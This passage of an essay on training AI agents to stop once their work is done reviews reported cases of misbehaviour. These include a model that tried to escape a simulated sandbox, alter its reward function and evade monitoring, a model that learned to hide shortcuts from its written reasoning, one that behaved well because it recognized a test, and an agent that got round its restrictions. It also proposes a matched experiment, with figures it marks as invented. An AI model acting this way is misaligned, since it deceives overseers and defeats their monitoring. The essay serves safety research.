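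It is harder to tell whether the companies' rules work, because the public evidence compares one generation of models with the next, rather than two versions of one model trained with and without the passages on scope. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model of that name is less inclined than its predecessors to push on with tasks that can't be done. He also complains that Google changed which older model it used from one comparison to another, so that Argon always came out ahead. Argon also recognizes tests more often than earlier models. In one test, it reasoned that it must not hijack a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. It might not show the same restraint in a situation that no researcher seemed likely to write about.

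*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging about the use of forbidden methods, but a model that never cheats could still keep working on a task it has already finished.

Training can also weaken a rule by rewarding behavior that conflicts with it. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, after it had begun creating them faster than it could check them. More than a tenth had some problem. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating had once been rewarded, and tested it in harder simulations. The model tried to break out of a simulated sandbox,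 attack simulated infrastructure, change its own reward function and evade monitoring. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests.

In the experiment, cheating learned in training carried over to harder and stranger situations. People who want to train restraint need restraint to carry over in the same way. If cheating spreads this readily and restraint spreads only in part, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but nobody has trained the two in matched experiments.

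### A penalty that fell on the wrong thing

An accident at Google produced something that looks a lot like the "surface patch" Yudkowsky and Soares predict. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts fell by mistake on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

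- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the solutions.
- At the start, the model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of the shortcuts it took. By the end, the figure was 36.4 per cent.

As a rough illustration, a model that takes 100 shortcuts at the start leaves 11 unmentioned. If the 26 per cent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, the model takes 126 at the end and leaves 46 unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

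This result is relevant to the prediction because it shows gradient descent finding the easiest way to avoid a penalty. Training penalized the model for mentioning shortcuts, and it learned to stop mentioning them while still taking them. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked very well. By analogy, a penalty for visible overwork might teach an agent to do its extra work where nobody measures it, for instance in a background process or through a helper.

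But Google's accident wasn't an attempt to train restraint. The penalty didn't reduce the reward for taking shortcuts, so there was no reason to expect the model to stop taking them. A penalty on the shortcuts might have produced a model that took fewer, or one that hid them better, and we can't tell which from this run. The run was also small and involved cheating, whereas the prediction concerns overwork in systems capable of curing cancer. The result is a good reason not to train on a model's written reasoning. According to the same report, Google avoids training against its monitors.

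Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses a different case, in which an internal OpenAI model kept getting round its restrictions to complete tasks. Mowshowitz argues that developers who use such incidents to find the underlying fault may succeed, while those who patch one symptom after another are "sitting on a time bomb". It is hard to tell which of these a developer has done. MONA and the neutrality training change the agent's incentives, so they aren't patches in the sense of Google's accident. But their effects on new tasks are untested or partial, which could mean either that the fix is shallow or that small models imperfectly learned a real disposition.

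### Training the habit, then training past it

An experiment that could decide between these would have to train a system to stop, then track what happens to that behaviour as the system improves. It would also have to be safe to run. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* explains that researchers can't safely train AI systems in the situations where misbehaviour would matter most, so they have to train them elsewhere and hope that the behaviour carries over.

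Researchers could start with several models from one family, from small to the strongest available, and make two copies of each. Both copies would train on the same wide mix of jobs, but only one would be penalized for anything it did after the work had passed an outside check, including starting background processes and helpers. Both would then train for a long time on much harder problems, with each run ending automatically as soon as the problem was solved. This second stage would make the models more capable without rewarding or punishing what they do after finishing.

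The test jobs would be of kinds that neither copy had seen. Each would leave the agent with working tools, plenty of budget and a small but real doubt about whether the job was done. Researchers would mix the tests with ordinary requests to make them hard to recognize, and would count the agents' actions from the computers' logs. Given Google's accident, they should not use the agents' own accounts for this count.

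These invented figures for the share of jobs with unrequested extra work show how the possible outcomes would differ:

| | Familiar jobs | Unfamiliar jobs | Unfamiliar jobs after the harder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without the penalty | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Copy with the penalty, if it learns a surface patch | 2% | 25% | 40% |
| Copy with the penalty, if it learns to stop and then loses the habit | 2% | 4% | 35% |
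| Copy with the penalty, if the habit lasts | 2% | 4% | 5% |

The second row would support the claim that stopping is hard to train into a system, and the third would support the separate claim that it is easily lost. If the strongest models matched the third row while the small ones matched the fourth, that would be especially good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If models of every size matched the fourth row, Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong about systems up to the level of the strongest model tested.

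The copies should also be compared on ordinary hard tasks, where a first attempt usually fails. If the copy that stops when it finishes also gives up more often on unfinished tasks, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that useful work and perseverance are hard to separate, and companies will have a reason to train away the habit of stopping.
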